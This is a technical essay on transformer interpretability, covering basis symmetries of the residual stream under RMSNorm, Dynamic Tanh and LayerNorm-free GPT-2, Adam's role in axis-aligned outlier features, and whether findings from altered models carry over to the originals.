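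4. Multiply every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by $Q$ on the right. An update $u$ becomes $uQ$, and $xQ + uQ = (x+u)Q$.
5. Multiply the unembedding by $Q^T$ on the left, which cancels the rotation and leaves the logits unchanged.

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this invariance and used it to compress models. They rotated the stream so that its coordinates lined up with its principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for most of its activity, and then deleted the least active coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on tasks without examples in the prompt. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so all of the loss comes from the deletion.

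A direction's activity only partly indicates how much it matters. In *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) also accounted for how sensitive the output is to each direction. At the 30% pruning level, Llama 3.2 3B had a perplexity of 30.1 with this method, compared with 57.2 with SliceGPT and 11.8 without pruning.

Rotations also help researchers merge models. Averaging the weights of two separately trained transformers usually gives a bad model, partly because the two use different coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) rotates one model's stream to match the other's and also matches up their neurons and heads. Interpolating between two GPT-2 models then caused little or no increase in loss. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*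 (Li and Shen, 2026) transforms both models instead of one. The increase in loss was nearly zero for models with 160 million parameters and small for models with billions.

### A fixed scale allows any invertible change of basis

Rotations are one kind of change of basis. More generally, an invertible matrix $A$ is harmless if some matrix $B$ satisfies

$$N(xA) = N(x)\,B \quad\text{for every } x,$$

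because the writing weights can then absorb $A$ and the reading weights can absorb the inverse of $B$. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, use this condition to define the symmetry group of an activation function. It works equally well for normalization layers and their replacements. The skip connections add vectors from all depths together, so the same $A$ has to work for every layer that reads the stream.

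For RMSNorm, the condition allows a rotation combined with one positive rescaling of the whole stream, as Li and Shen point out. It allows nothing else, because the condition is equivalent to $xA = c(x)\,xB$ with $c(x) = \lVert xA\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$. Multiplying by $B^{-1}$ gives $xAB^{-1} = c(x)\,x$, so $AB^{-1}$ scales every vector without changing its direction. A matrix can do this only if it scales all vectors equally, so $c$ is a constant. $A$ therefore multiplies every length by the same number, which makes it a rescaled rotation.

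When the scale is fixed, so that $N(x) = x/\bar\sigma$, the condition holds for any invertible $A$ because $xA/\bar\sigma = (x/\bar\sigma)A$. Godfrey and colleagues list the same group, all invertible matrices, for the identity function. The result for normalization-free transformers follows from the definition.

In such a model, even lengths and angles in the residual stream lose their special status. Suppose one feature writes along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. The matrix

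$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, and the reading weights can undo the change exactly. The cosine similarity between two features is therefore partly a matter of which basis the weights happen to use. With RMSNorm, the angle has a definite role, because it affects the length of the features' sum and therefore σ.

A component's effect on the logits does not depend on the basis. Neither does the strength with which one component's output weights feed into another's input weights, because $W_{\mathrm{out}}A\,A^{-1}W_{\mathrm{in}} = W_{\mathrm{out}}W_{\mathrm{in}}$. Both are safer to measure in a LayerNorm-free model than lengths and angles. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is less safe because its reconstruction error is a squared distance. Stretching some directions makes errors along them count for more, so the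 SAE might find different features in a model with exactly the same function.

This larger freedom requires removing every normalization layer. The default version of TaperNorm keeps the final one, so its stream allows only rotations and the overall rescaling. GPT-2 has another restriction because it uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. A rotation keeps the two copies equal, since $(W_EQ)^T = Q^TW_E^T$, but a general $A$ makes them differ, so researchers would have to store them separately.

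### Dynamic Tanh allows only reordering and sign flips

Take $x = (2, 0)$ and rotate it by 45 degrees, which gives (1.41, 1.41). Both vectors have σ = 1.41, so the order of operations makes no difference to RMSNorm. DyT with α = 1 and no gain or bias gives different results:

| Layer | Apply the layer, then rotate | Rotate, then apply the layer |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| DyT | (0.68, 0.68) | (0.89, 0.89) |

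In the first case, tanh reduces the 2 to 0.96, and the rotation divides this between the two coordinates. In the second, tanh acts on two smaller numbers and shrinks each one less.

The difference can be much larger in a wide model. With 768 coordinates and α = 1, a vector of length 20 produces an output of length 1 if it lies along one axis, and of length 17 if it is spread evenly over all the coordinates.

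To find which changes of basis DyT does allow, write the condition for one output coordinate $j$:

$$\tanh\Big(\alpha\sum_i x_iA_{ij}\Big) = \sum_i B_{ij}\tanh(\alpha x_i).$$

Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$A_{ij}\,\tanh'\Big(\alpha\sum_k x_kA_{kj}\Big) = B_{ij}\,\tanh'(\alpha x_i).$$

The right side depends only on $x_i$. If column $j$ of $A$ had a second nonzero entry $A_{kj}$, changing $x_k$ would change the left side but not the right, which is impossible. So each new coordinate is one old coordinate times some number $c$.

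That leaves $\tanh(\alpha cx) = b\tanh(\alpha x)$. Both sides level off for large $x$, so $b$ must be 1 or −1, and the slopes at zero match only if $c = b$. The allowed matrices can reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, but not mix them.

Godfrey and colleagues proved the first half of this for nearly all nonlinear elementwise functions. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) gives the full result for tanh. Theus and colleagues list only permutations for tanh, omitting the sign flips. These papers cover ordinary activation functions rather than DyT, but the condition is the same once DyT's gain and bias are folded in.

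DyT's definition also allows the whole stream to be rescaled. Multiplying the stream by a positive number $g$ and dividing every layer's α by $g$ leaves αx unchanged. Because each layer has only one α, the same $g$ must apply to every coordinate.

| Layer, after folding | Allowed changes of basis | Continuous degrees of freedom at width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | Any invertible matrix | 589,824 |
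| RMSNorm | Rotations and one overall rescaling | 294,529 |
| DyT | Reordering, sign flips and one overall rescaling | 1 |

There could in principle be other ways to rewrite a DyT model that don't amount to a change of basis. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) rules them out for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, but its theorem doesn't cover transformers. It shows that two such tanh networks that compute the same function differ only in the order and signs of their neurons.

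Squashing creates preferred axes when it is applied to each coordinate separately. The idea behind Holonorm is to shrink the whole vector by an amount that depends only on its length. Such a function commutes with rotations, so it creates no preferred axes. BHyT divides by σ and then applies tanh to each coordinate, so it has preferred axes, as DyT does.

### The symmetry breaks mainly where values are large

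For small inputs, $\tanh(\alpha x) \approx \alpha x$, and DyT behaves like a fixed scale. Repeating the example with vectors of different lengths shows how quickly this changes:

| Vector before rotation | Each output if the rotation comes last | Each output if the rotation comes first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.7% |
| (1, 0) | 0.539 | 0.609 | 13% |
| (2, 0) | 0.682 | 0.888 | 30% |
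| (10, 0) | 0.707 | 1.000 | 41% |

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats the nonlinear parts of a transformer as disturbances of an ideal symmetry. In a DyT model, channels whose values always stay small could be mixed almost freely. Only channels with large values would have firmly fixed axes.

It is unclear how many channels that is in a DyT language model, because Zhu and colleagues measured the share of small values only in LayerNorm models for images and speech. The largest activation in the DyT model from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* is 153. With an α of 0.2, one of the usual starting values for a model of that size, tanh would be flat at that activation.

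### Gains can also fix the axes

An RMSNorm model also has preferred axes as long as its gains remain separate parameters. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that a rotation $Q$ then works only if $Q^T\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,Q$ is still diagonal in every layer. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, only reordering and sign flips meet this condition. In the five public models Sweeney checked, including Llama 3.2 1B, some coordinates had equal gains within a layer, but no pair had equal gains in every layer.

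In their stored form, these models therefore allow the same reorderings and sign flips as a DyT model. Folding the gains makes them allow all rotations again, but DyT's tanh cannot be folded.

Gains are harder to fold when a model normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the stream, as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do. Moving that gain backward into the output weights would change σ, and moving it forward would require passing it through the addition. Rotating such a model requires replacing the gain with a full matrix, so if the gains all differ in size, the standard architecture again allows only reordering the axes and flipping their signs. Training can also favor particular axes when the architecture does not. For example, the Adam optimizer can cause this because it scales the update to each weight separately.

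Even where the axes are special, their order and signs are arbitrary. Sweeney reordered the coordinates of Qwen2.5 1.5B and flipped some of their signs, then transferred a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes for a task. The original adapter classified sentence sentiment with 94.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 94.4% when the transfer accounted for both the new order and the signs, but fell to 52.3%, no better than the model without an adapter, when it accounted only for the order. We likewise could not use a claim about coordinate 512 in one DyT model to infer anything about coordinate 512 in another.

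### MLP neurons keep their axes in every case

The hidden neurons of an MLP layer keep their privileged basis whichever layer comes before them, because the theorem of Godfrey and colleagues applies to their activation function as it does to tanh. The allowed transformations depend on the function. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, allows only reordering the neurons. ReLU also allows multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number. Li and Shen describe a similar rescaling in the gated MLPs of Llama models, for the branch that doesn't pass through the activation function.

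Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with ReLU. They transformed the weights and biases that feed one activation layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reordering and positive rescaling, so the later layers could not simply learn to undo a rotation.

Attention heads are less restrictive. Multiplying a head's value weights by any invertible matrix and its output weights by the inverse doesn't change the head's output, and a similar change works for queries and keys unless the method of encoding positions interferes. In a GPT-2 model with fixed scales, neither the stream nor the inside of a head has preferred axes, but individual MLP neurons remain natural units of analysis. When Yukhimchuk and colleagues disguised their models, they could likewise rotate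 the residual stream freely but only shuffle the MLP neurons.

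## Do trained models actually align features with the axes?

Rotating the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm changes the weights but not the function they compute, so the loss is the same for every orientation. But training produces only one of these equivalent models, and the optimizer can make some orientations more likely than others.

### Anthropic's search for the cause

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This should not happen if features are oriented arbitrarily relative to the axes, because a large feature would then contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length to each of the $d$ coordinates.

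Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. At a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of 131,000 tokens. To avoid relying on such a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which for a vector with a mean near zero is

$$K(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

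If all features point in random directions, the coordinates of their sum follow a bell curve, and $K$ is about 3. (Some researchers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis".) A higher value means the axes are special. A value of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because aligned features could also have values that follow a bell curve.

The model's kurtosis was far above 3. Applying a random rotation to the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

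LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of axis alignment because its gains and mean subtraction depend on the axes. But a model that instead used an RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates performed just as well, and its kurtosis was at least as high.

They also considered numerical precision. Computers lose small numbers when adding them to large ones, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model changed its loss by much less than the usual difference between random seeds. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both matched the baseline's loss, so transformers don't need preferred axes to train well.

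| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the layers' own axes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | The same, since the axes coincide |
| One rotation shared by all layers | About 3 | Similar to the baseline |
| A different rotation at every read and write | About 3 | Slightly above 3 |

The outliers therefore align with the axes in which the model stores its weights, and they become large only when the layers share those axes. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, seemed the most likely cause because it adjusts each stored weight separately. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah called this conclusion provisional because they had not trained a model with another optimizer.

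### Changing the optimizer removes the outliers

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign, Adam's first step is equally large in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves equally far in both coordinates, but in the original axes that step points along (1, 0). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient, would move along (3, 1) in both cases.

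In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for SGD. RMSProp, which like Adam scales each weight's update separately, gave a kurtosis of 70.

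*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites some evidence from a larger model. Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid privileged bases, and the model did not develop the usual outliers.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested which changes of axes affect Adam. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix from incomplete measurements by learning two factors whose product should equal it. Rotating both factors together leaves the product unchanged. Singh trained from each starting point, from a reordered and sign-flipped version of it, and from rotated versions. The rotations moved the starting weights about as far as the reordering and sign flips did.

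| Optimizer | Change in the learned matrix after reordering and sign flips | Change after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | None, apart from rounding | 33% |
| Gradient descent | None, apart from rounding | None, apart from rounding |

The same thing happened in small transformers. Singh rotated the queries and keys inside each attention head, which doesn't change what the head computes, and trained the original and rotated models on identical data. With Adam, the two models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their combined query-key weights differed by 56%. With SGD, they differed only by rounding error.

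These experiments rotate the inside of a factorization or an attention head rather than the residual stream, so they show that Adam depends on the axes but do not show outliers forming. In the matrix task, no orientation gave better results on average, but orientation matters a great deal in other tasks. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer network to separate clusters of points in a plane. With the original data, Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, it learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one from gradient descent.

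Adam is thus the main cause of the outliers, at least in small models. It is still unclear how scaling each weight separately produces a few enormous coordinates, and Caples and Neuhaus list this as an open question.

### Do independently trained models contradict this?

If Adam ties features to the axes, two models trained from different random seeds should differ mainly in which axis each feature uses. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models and found a relationship between them that looks much less orderly.

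McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one model and applied it to the others. At most layers, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. McCann then computed the rotation $R$ that best maps one model's activations onto another's. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the $\sqrt{2\times 512} = 32$ expected for a random rotation of 512 coordinates. Their eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations.

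But these two results can't rule out axis alignment. Suppose every feature had its own axis and the seed decided which one. $R$ would then only reorder coordinates and flip signs. The squared distance from the identity is

$$\lVert R - I\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is close to zero for a random reordering as well as for a random rotation, so both give a distance of about 32. Their eigenvalues would be hard to tell apart too, because those of a large random reordering also spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

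A third test does distinguish the two cases. McCann searched for the reordering closest to each $R$ and found an average distance of 29.6, the same as for a random rotation. If $R$ were a reordering, the distance would be 0, or about 23 if half the coordinates also had flipped signs and the search did not allow sign flips. Most of the residual stream is therefore not aligned with the axes in the same way across seeds.

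This is compatible with high kurtosis because a few coordinates can produce it. In a vector of 1,280 numbers, one coordinate 20 times as large as the rest raises kurtosis from 3 to about 74. If one coordinate of each Pythia model matched perfectly and the others were randomly rotated, the distance to the nearest reordering would fall by only about 0.03, which is as large as the reported spread.

Adam may therefore align a few outlier features with the axes and leave the others in orientations that depend on the random seed. Measuring kurtosis in the same nine models, with and without their largest coordinates, would test this.

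The rotation accounts for only part of the difference between seeds. Even after applying it, McCann found that the average correlation between the same SAE feature's activity in two models was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Explained variance can be high despite these low correlations because it depends mostly on the directions with the largest activity.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found a similar difference between seeds in models the size of GPT-2 Small. After he aligned two of the models by their output directions, their internal representations of concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. Both models were trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, so Adam does not lead every seed to the same orientation.

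### Dynamic Tanh adds a second preference for the same axes

Rotating the coordinates affects both DyT and Adam, but reordering them or flipping their signs does not. A DyT model trained with Adam therefore has two sources of preferred axes, and the axes are the same because the tanh acts on the coordinates that index the weights Adam updates. In a LayerNorm-free GPT-2 with fixed scales, the architecture has no preferred axes, so any alignment comes from training.

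Adam and DyT may still have opposite effects. Adam tends to produce a few coordinates with very large values, but DyT shrinks a long vector much more if it lies along one axis than if it is spread over many. Training could therefore spread large features over many axes instead of placing them on one. That would lower kurtosis, which is 1 when all coordinates have the same magnitude. A DyT model could have a kurtosis near 3 because the two effects cancel.

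Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how strongly a function $f$ depends on the axes. Their equivariance error compares rotating before and after applying $f$, averaged over random rotations $Q$ and the network's own values $z$:

$$E = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(zQ) - f(z)Q\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(z)\rVert^2}.$$

A fixed scale gives 0, and a function that keeps only each coordinate's sign gives about 0.73 for bell-shaped inputs. Networks with 16 layers were trained to classify handwritten digits. Each layer multiplied the residual stream by a weight matrix, applied $\tanh(gx)$ and added the result back to the stream. The gain $g$ plays the same role as DyT's α.

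| Gain $g$ | Equivariance error | Similarity of adjacent layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.862 | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.651 | 97.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.604 | 97.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.642 | 97.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.121 | 0.952 | 93.0% |

Reducing the gain by a factor of 50 reduced the error by only a factor of about 5. The inputs to the tanh were so large that at a gain of 1, more than 90% of its outputs were close to −1 or 1. A small α in a DyT model likewise doesn't guarantee weak axis preference, because the size of the activations matters too. But if most DyT inputs stay in the straight part of the curve, as Zhu and colleagues saw with LayerNorm, the error should be well below 0.6.

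The third column measures whether adjacent layers respond most strongly to similar directions. Across 12 nonlinear networks, this similarity generally rose with equivariance error (a rank correlation of 0.89), but it did not follow the error within the tanh series, which used only one seed. High similarity also shows only that layers share an orientation, which could be unrelated to the coordinate axes.

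In a more direct test, Jeong and colleagues rotated the layers of trained networks relative to each other. In a linear network, they could compensate for the rotations exactly, and accuracy stayed at 91.5%. With ReLU, another elementwise function, exact compensation is impossible, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 10.3%. An elementwise nonlinearity on the stream therefore does keep the layers in a shared coordinate system.

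### Outliers shrink when normalization is gone

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found high kurtosis in pre-norm transformers with every normalization layer it tested. Kurtosis was highest with a form of RMSNorm that has no trainable gains, which is more evidence that the gains do not cause it.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found a far smaller peak activation in a model that replaced RMSNorm altogether with DyT than in its RMSNorm counterpart. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) also found smaller peak activations in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model with DyT. Qiu and colleagues saw the same reduction, but their DyT models trained less stably and performed worse, which they attribute to losing the rescaling that outliers cause through σ.

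That mechanism could explain why normalized models develop huge values, but not why those values lie on an axis, since a vector of the same length in any other direction would raise σ just as much. Normalization may therefore explain the size of the outliers, while Adam explains their position. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out LayerNorm's dependence on the axes as a cause, but all their models still had some form of normalization, so they did not test this explanation.

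### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of axis alignment in a DyT language model or a LayerNorm-free GPT-2. The DyT studies above report the size of the largest activations, which provides little information about the other features. *SCALAR* trained SAEs on a small DyT model, but used them to count connections between features.

The GPT-2 case would be easy to check by computing the kurtosis of activations in the original, vanilla fine-tuned and LayerNorm-free models on the same text. This would show whether the outliers survive the removal of LayerNorm, but not whether a model trained without normalization develops them, because the LayerNorm-free models inherited their orientation from ordinary GPT-2.

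To separate the causes, researchers would need to train matched models from scratch, combining three kinds of layer with two optimizers:

| Layer | Trained with Adam | Trained with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm with a single gain | Preference from Adam | No known preference |
| Fixed scale, reached by gradual removal | Preference from Adam | No known preference |
| DyT | Preference from Adam and tanh | Preference from tanh |

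The DyT model trained with SGD is the most informative because any alignment there must come from the tanh. A variant of Anthropic's rotation experiment could also separate the effects of Adam and the tanh. Researchers could put a fixed random rotation between each DyT layer and the weights after it, and the inverse rotation after each set of weights that writes to the residual stream. The model could still learn the same functions, but Adam and the tanh would favor different axes. Measuring kurtosis along both sets of axes would show which has more influence.

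Researchers who measure kurtosis should report first tokens separately, repeat the measurement without the few largest coordinates, and treat values below 3 as evidence of special axes too.

Researchers should also test whether single coordinates are interpretable. For each coordinate, a person or a language model could read the passages where its value is highest, write a description, and use that description to predict the coordinate's value on new text. Doing the same for random directions in the same model would give a baseline. If descriptions of coordinates predict no better than descriptions of random directions, the axes are of no practical use for interpretation, even if their kurtosis is high.

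The experiment would take little compute at small scale. Caples and Neuhaus trained their Adam model in under 15 minutes on one H100 GPU. An SGD run with 16 times as many steps would take about four hours, so training all six models with five seeds each would take less than three days. The main risk is that DyT, which is already sensitive to its settings, may not train well with SGD.

### Would aligned axes help an analyst?

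The best-known aligned coordinates carry little information about the text because their values barely change from token to token. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* shows two such outliers in GPT-2 Small, one positive and one negative, which also stay nearly the same across blocks. These coordinates can also distort comparisons between tokens. In the earlier example, the coordinate 20 times as large as the rest makes up 24% of the vector's squared length, so two otherwise unrelated tokens that share it would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24.

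Some individual coordinates may be more useful. *Finding the Uncertainty Vector in GPT2 Scale Transformers* singles out coordinate 275 of one model for its unusual behavior. But a few such cases don't show that most coordinates have a clear meaning.

Models also have too few coordinates to give each feature its own. GPT-2 Small has 768, while researchers often train SAEs with tens of thousands of features. If even a few thousand of those features are real, most coordinates must carry several, no matter how strongly training favors the axes.

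Researchers may be able to choose useful axes themselves instead of relying on training. Oskin drew a random basis in advance and added a loss term that pushed activations in the middle layers to be uncorrelated along its directions. The models adopted the chosen basis with no loss of quality. However, uncorrelated coordinates can still mix concepts. If two independent concepts are equally strong, their sum and difference are also uncorrelated, but neither isolates one concept.

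In a DyT model, features that write to the same coordinate can mask each other, so analysts would have reason to examine single coordinates even if each one mixed many concepts.

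## Do findings from a LayerNorm-free model apply to the original?

When researchers calculate an exact effect in a LayerNorm-free GPT-2, the result describes that model, whose weights differ from those of OpenAI's original GPT-2. How much this matters depends on which model they want to understand.

### Two reasons to study an altered model

Heimersheim's main aim is to fully understand one capable language model, whichever it is. GPT-2 Small is only a convenient example, so a version without LayerNorm that predicts text almost as well could serve the same purpose. He therefore proposes this version as a model organism, a simple system that researchers study for general lessons, as biologists study fruit flies. He would consider fully understanding even one such model a major success, and any insights that carry over to larger models with LayerNorm a bonus.

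This aim doesn't require the two models to work the same way. But a complete explanation of the altered model would leave out anything that ordinary models do through σ, so it would be less general than a complete explanation of GPT-2.

The other aim is to understand the original model by studying the LayerNorm-free one in its place. Heimersheim writes that he doesn't know whether findings would transfer. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution because the internals of the original and LayerNorm-free models are similar but not identical. In their blog post, they are less cautious and offer the LayerNorm-free models as "drop-in replacements" for interpretability work.

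### How similar are the models inside?

Fine-tuning was short and started from GPT-2's own weights, so large parts of the model probably changed little. In both GPT-2 Small and Medium, the same seven neurons rank highest as confidence neurons in the original, vanilla fine-tuned and LayerNorm-free versions. But the ranking uses only the weights, and these neurons no longer affect the output once LayerNorm is removed. Similar weights therefore don't guarantee that a component still has the same function.

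Activation patching of the residual stream on the indirect-object prompts gave very similar results across depths and positions in all three versions of GPT-2 Small. Information about the names therefore seems to move between tokens at about the same depths in each version. But this test doesn't show which heads move it, since a different head in the same block could produce the same results.

Heimersheim's main reason to expect transfer comes from research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of base models and of the chat models fine-tuned from them. They then replaced each model's activations with the reconstructions from either SAE and measured the loss. The results for Mistral 7B were:

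| Model | SAE trained on | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Chat | Base | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% |
| Base | Base | 1.51 | 1.63 | 68.1% |
| Base | Chat | 1.51 | 1.79 | 52.6% |

The base SAE works almost as well in the chat model as the chat model's own SAE. Transfer is weaker in the other direction, where the chat SAE raises the base model's loss by 0.28, more than twice as much as the base SAE does. Applying an SAE trained on a LayerNorm-free model to the original also goes from a fine-tuned model back to its source, so this weaker direction is the relevant one.

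Transfer also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. It worked again for the newer Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base-model SAEs raised the fine-tuned model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on that model did. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers relied on such transfer when they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to later versions.

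All these models kept their normalization layers, though, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when those layers are removed. Kissane and colleagues also had to exclude tokens with unusually long vectors, because the SAEs from the other model reconstructed them very badly. These made up under 1% of tokens and were mostly the special token at the start of a text. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 changes the vectors of first tokens more than any others.

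Retraining the SAE briefly may fix this problem. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned their base SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model and got results comparable to those of a chat SAE trained on 800 million, without excluding any tokens. But even perfect reconstruction would only show that the two models have similar activations. An SAE could reconstruct a confidence neuron's output equally well in both versions of GPT-2, although only the original uses that output.

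### Which changes come from removing LayerNorm?

Comparison with the vanilla fine-tuned model separates the effects of removing LayerNorm from those of further training. The first column of changes below shows the effect of fine-tuning alone, and the second shows what changed when the researchers also removed LayerNorm.

| Property | From original to vanilla fine-tuned | From vanilla fine-tuned to LayerNorm-free |
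|---|---|---|
| Long first-token vectors (Medium) | Remain | Disappear |
| Effect of confidence neurons (Medium) | Becomes weaker | Disappears |
| Error of direct logit attribution (Small) | Rises from 49% to 58%, possibly by chance | Falls to zero |
| Average entropy (XL) | Falls by 0.038 | Rises by 0.023 |

The control is especially useful for XL's entropy, where the two steps have opposite effects. Comparing only the original and LayerNorm-free models would show a small drop of 0.015 and hide both changes. The second column also includes any effects of the auxiliary loss, which the control lacked.

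### Freezing the scale in the original model

The main alternative is to keep the original model and freeze σ during the analysis. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic to study an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.
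2. Run the original model on one prompt and record its attention patterns, the σ of every token at every normalization layer, and the transcoder's errors.
3. Build a replacement model for this prompt that treats all these recorded values as constants. Its output matches the original's exactly.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest connections as an attribution graph.

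With these values constant, the input to a feature $t$, before its activation function, is a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ (or another source, such as an input token), and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt.

The graph can't explain anything the method holds constant. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

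Freezing σ has a similar drawback. If a feature affects the output only by lengthening the residual stream, as a confidence neuron does, its direct connection to the logits will be close to zero. A graph may also leave out how a model discards old information. In many models, including GPT-2, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that later layers write larger vectors to reduce the influence of earlier ones, because a larger σ shrinks everything already in the stream. With σ frozen, a graph can show that an old feature has little influence left, but not which later components reduced that influence.

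A LayerNorm-free model keeps an average version of this effect if its later layers divide by larger constants. It can't adjust those constants for each token, so it may handle old information differently from the original.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address the other frozen part, attention patterns. They explain these patterns through interactions between features and add the results to the graphs. Attention scores still depend on LayerNorm's σ, so removing LayerNorm would complement their method.

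Researchers at several other organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended attribution graphs, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia.

### How interventions test the frozen description

Ameisen and colleagues check a graph by changing a feature in the original model, for example by reversing its sign, and comparing the result with the graph's prediction. The open-source program *circuit-tracer*, which makes these graphs, also lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes.

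The Anthropic experiments kept attention patterns at their recorded values during these interventions, so the tests couldn't detect errors caused by freezing attention. The paper describes no such restriction on the scale σ in the original model, so the tests could detect errors caused by freezing it.

The researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Direct connections are almost certain to pass this kind of test, because the intervention nearly repeats the calculation that produced the graph. Effects that pass through intermediate features are more informative.

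They also made the same changes in the original and replacement models and compared the effects at later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). With depth, the direction gradually became less accurate, while the size could become extremely wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization causes the errors in size. A real normalization layer cancels any change in the residual stream's length, but a frozen one passes it on. Repeating the experiment on the vanilla and LayerNorm-free versions of GPT-2 would test this explanation. If it is right, the errors in size should be much smaller without LayerNorm.

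### Does easy removal show that freezing is harmless?

Heimersheim argues that findings from a LayerNorm-free model probably apply to the original. GPT-2 performs well without LayerNorm after brief fine-tuning, so he concludes that the layers have no important role in language modeling and that freezing them probably doesn't hide important behavior.

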